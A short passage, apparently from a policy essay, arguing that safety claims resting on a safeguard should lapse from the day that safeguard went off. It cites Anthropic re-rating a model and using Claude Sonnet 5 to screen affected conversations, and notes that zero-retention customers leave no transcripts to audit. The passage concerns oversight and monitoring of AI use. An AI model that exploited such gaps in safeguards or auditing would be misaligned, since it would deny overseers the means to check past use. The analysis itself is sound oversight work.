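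If a safeguard turns out to have been off, any safety claim that relied on it should lapse from the day the gap began, even if no one noticed until later. Anthropic did something like this when it corrected its February rating. It also used Claude Sonnet 5 to review the affected conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and most of the rest came from red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

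Anthropic could make that check because it still had the raw transcripts. For a customer with zero data retention, the developer would have no transcripts to search. It could repair the safeguard but couldn't show that the customer's past use had been safe.
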